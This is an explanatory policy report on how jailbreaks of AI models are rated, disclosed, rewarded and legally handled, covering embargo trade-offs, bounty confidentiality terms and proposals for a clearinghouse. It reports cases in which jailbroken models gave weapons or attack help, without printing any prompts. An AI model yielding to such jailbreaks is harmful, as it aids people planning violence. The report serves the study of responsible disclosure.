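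By November, a proposal to rate jailbreaks had moved from one company to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Forum's proposed system is modelled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The system is still only a proposal, and a common scale will settle few arguments unless different graders give the same finding similar scores.

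### Publish, report or hold back

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can publish everything, report it privately and publish after a deadline, or keep it secret. In software security, researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the company a deadline, typically a few months, to repair it before they publish.

A rough calculation shows why full publication is hard to justify as a first step. Exposure can be estimated by multiplying the number of people who could misuse a jailbreak by the number of days until the developer blocks it. If five people know a privately reported method and the repair takes 60 days, the exposure is 300 person-days. If publication gives 2,000 people the method and the developer blocks it in three days, the exposure is 6,000 person-days. The developer would have to block the published method in less than 3.6 hours to keep exposure below that of the private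 report.

Keeping a jailbreak secret is also risky, because other people may find the same method. If they do so independently, at an average rate of one discovery every ten months, the chance that somebody else has found it after *t* months is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/10), which is 26% after three months and 91% after two years. A short embargo is therefore much safer than indefinite silence, if the developer uses the time to fix the problem.

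In July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker withheld what they said was a universal method because they feared it would lead to model bans. That fear is understandable after what happened to Fable 5, and withholding a method from the public is reasonable. But withholding it from the developer as well protects the model's availability while leaving it less secure, because a real weakness would go unrepaired. It also prevents anyone else from testing whether the claim is true.

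The three choices also leave out a useful distinction between announcing that a jailbreak exists and explaining how to do it. For its July leaderboard, FAR.AI published the success rates and a general description of its techniques, but removed details that could help an attacker. Timm and colleagues sent companies an unredacted version before the release and gave those affected full transcripts of the jailbroken conversations. Governments, safety institutes, other leading developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted report.

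Even redacted results carry some risk. The leaderboard shows which models are cheapest to jailbreak and the domains where they are weakest, and Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker could compare models to find a more helpful one. The results were current as of the week of July 13 and the leaderboard appeared the same month, so the companies had less than three weeks to act on them before publication. But publication also showed customers and governments which safeguards were weak, and gave the companies a public ranking to improve on.

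Disclosure in stages seems about right for jailbreaks that could help with mass-casualty weapons. Soon after telling the developer, researchers can announce that a jailbreak exists and how severe it is. They can describe the general mechanism once the affected companies have fixed it, and they never need to publish the working prompts or the dangerous answers. If a company misses the deadline, researchers can say so publicly and give the details to a government institute.

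### What the UK institutes took from software security

In UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, published in September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security authority, considered how far software disclosure practices apply to AI safeguards. They broadly supported programmes through which outsiders can report ways around a model's safeguards, with or without a reward. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they expected such programmes to keep safeguards up to date after release and encourage responsible disclosure. "Public" in that headline means that members of the public may send reports, not that the two bodies wanted people to post jailbreaks online.

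The institutes' practical advice was mostly about preparation. They advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, to review their own systems and deal with any weaknesses before inviting reports, and to make each report easy to track and reproduce. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* includes their warning that a company without mature security and disclosure processes may mishandle the reports it receives. Sorting reports can also take a lot of staff time, and the institutes cautioned that having a reporting programme does not by itself make a model safer.

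They left several of the hardest questions unanswered, including how to judge severity without knowing how someone will use a model, how companies should cooperate when an attack transfers between models, and how open the programmes should be. In June 2026, a government and a company faced the question about severity in practice, with no agreed answer.

### Where the software comparison fails

Jailbreaks can rarely be fixed completely, so a publication deadline of "when the flaw is fixed" is ambiguous. The developer and the researcher need to agree in advance on what counts as fixed, such as a maximum success rate for the original attack and for a set of new variations.

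A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, argues that universal jailbreaks are coordination problems rather than bugs in one company's product. If a researcher tells only one developer and publishes after that developer fixes its model, attackers can try the method on everyone else's models. The researcher would need to tell all the affected developers at the same time, but may not know which ones are affected without attacking their models too.

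Publishing a jailbreak after it has been fixed is safer for hosted models than publishing a repaired flaw is for most software, because the provider of a hosted model can protect every user at once. With most software, the published details can endanger customers who have not installed the update. Publication remains risky for open-weight models because old copies stay vulnerable permanently. The DeepSeek jailbreak, for example, still works on downloaded copies.

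The usual argument for telling the public, that people at risk can then protect themselves, is also weaker for jailbreaks. When a flaw puts a company's customers at risk, they can switch the product off or take other precautions. With a jailbreak, the customer is the attacker and the potential victims are other people, who can do very little with the technical details. Other developers, governments and independent researchers can use those details, but they can get them without full publication. The public has a better claim to know how often safeguards fail and how long companies take to respond.

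### Do criminals use published jailbreaks?

Terrorists and criminals use jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help repairing weapons, designing explosive devices and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks.

These cases show that jailbreaking has spread well beyond researchers and hobbyists. They are weaker evidence against publication, because they don't show where the attackers learned the techniques. A group that trains its members could take prompts from social media, buy them or write its own. But the training shows that people without much skill can pass techniques on to one another, which is the main danger of publishing a method that works.

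Criminals also have alternatives to jailbreaking. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security whom Rowe quotes, mentions WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots that their sellers openly market to criminals. If these tools are good enough for writing phishing emails, publishing a jailbreak for the same purpose gives criminals little extra help. It could help them much more with tasks that only the most capable models can do, so the case for secrecy is strongest for those tasks.

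Curran also warns that attackers can use AI to turn published demonstrations of software flaws into working attacks more quickly, which gives defenders less time after publication. The same probably applies to a published description of a jailbreak, since an attacker can ask another language model to turn a general idea into prompts. Removing the exact prompt from a publication may therefore offer less protection than it once did.

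### Does publicity speed up repairs?

There is little direct evidence. Providers tend to block widely shared wording, which is why Timm and colleagues reworded public prompts. This habit suggests that publicity does prompt some repairs, though often shallow ones.

Private reports can also lead to fast repairs. Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI had reported, and Anthropic replaced the Fable 5 classifier in under three weeks. A government was involved in both cases, so the developers had strong reasons to act even without publication.

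Reports from people with less influence can go without a real response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he received only an automated reply. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers, finds that companies dispute the severity of its findings, choose their own timetables and do not promise to act.

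Researchers who get no response may publish out of frustration. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities. They see the case as a warning to companies that make legal threats or go back on commitments. The threat of publication probably makes companies take private reports more seriously, but it works only if the researcher is free to publish, and many current agreements prohibit that.

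### Agreements that keep findings secret

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even jailbreaks that have since been fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

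Companies need some secrecy, since a leaked weapons jailbreak could cause harm before they block it. But these secrecy terms have no time limit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The agreement could therefore leave other models open to the same attack.

The terms may also put off good testers. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many commenters on the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have to stay silent and would have no recourse if the company rejected their work. Online commenters are a poor sample of skilled red-teamers, but one said the agreement was a lot to ask for work in their own field.

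Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also inform governments and any other affected developer. Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper was the researcher whom SpaceXAI ignored, so both have an interest in the matter. But a developer would lose little under their proposal beyond some control over its reputation.

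### The legal risk to testers

A researcher outside these programmes has less protection. Trying to get harmful answers generally breaks a developer's usage policy, so the developer can suspend the researcher's account. Many companies promise not to take action against people who report ordinary security flaws, but the promise often doesn't cover jailbreaks.

Criminal law adds to the uncertainty. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether persuading a model to write forbidden text counts as security research.

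New laws may not protect researchers. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that none included a safe harbour (legal protection) for AI-assisted security research. The bills place duties on developers, not researchers. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists. Such a duty could still affect researchers, because a developer may respond by blocking or banning anyone whose work looks like an attack.

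Developers also have a legal reason to avoid hearing about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove the developer negligent. A developer might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report. Lawmakers could counter this by making it worse for a developer to ignore a credible report than to act on it.

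The best-known proposal for protecting testers is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues. It asks developers not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts for doing the research. Both commitments matter because researchers who are protected from lawsuits still can't test a model without an account.

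In 2025 Longpre and a larger group extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws and protect researchers legally, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system addresses attacks that transfer between models, which a promise from a single company cannot solve.

A safe harbour could also shelter people who only pretend to be doing research. Anthropic suspected that some participants in its own bounty, whom it had selected, were using their access for other purposes. Rules about what researchers may keep, whom they must tell and how quickly would help to distinguish genuine researchers from pretenders. A company could also ask researchers to register an account before they start, so that its monitoring team knows what to expect.

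### What developers and governments offer now

As of August 2026, a researcher's options for handling a finding depended heavily on which company's model it affected. The table summarises the survey by Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Company | Weapons jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bounty, by application | Open reporting for Fable 5, unpaid | Weapons: only with consent. Cyber: after agreeing the timing |
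| OpenAI | Bounty, by application | No comparable open channel | Only with consent for bounty findings |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | Same | No agreement to sign |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | Same | No agreement to sign |
| Meta | Outside its disclosure programme | Same | No agreement to sign |

Anthropic's cyber channel, which it launched after the withdrawal of Fable 5, is the most open of these. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic runs a stricter programme for weapons because it has faced less outside pressure there, not because the risk is different. The harm that a leaked biology jailbreak could cause is also a plausible reason for more secrecy, but it would not justify permanently banning researchers from discussing a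 jailbreak that the company has already fixed.

The lack of payment may limit what people report through the channel. Anthropic itself has argued that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may sell one on a black market. An unpaid channel will attract people who want credit or a safer model, but it offers no financial incentive to someone who could sell a jailbreak to criminals.

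Governments mostly deal with developers. As part of the settlement over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, let them test the repairs, and take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order set up. It also promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. These commitments should make another surprise less likely, but they do little to help researchers who have no contacts in government or industry.

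An independent clearinghouse could help such people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want one that would accept reports all year, grade them consistently, and tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that developers finance, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities this way since 1988.

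Parts of such a system already exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about vulnerabilities under an agreement. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. Outsiders can use it to report a jailbreak that affects several companies, but it cannot make any of them respond.
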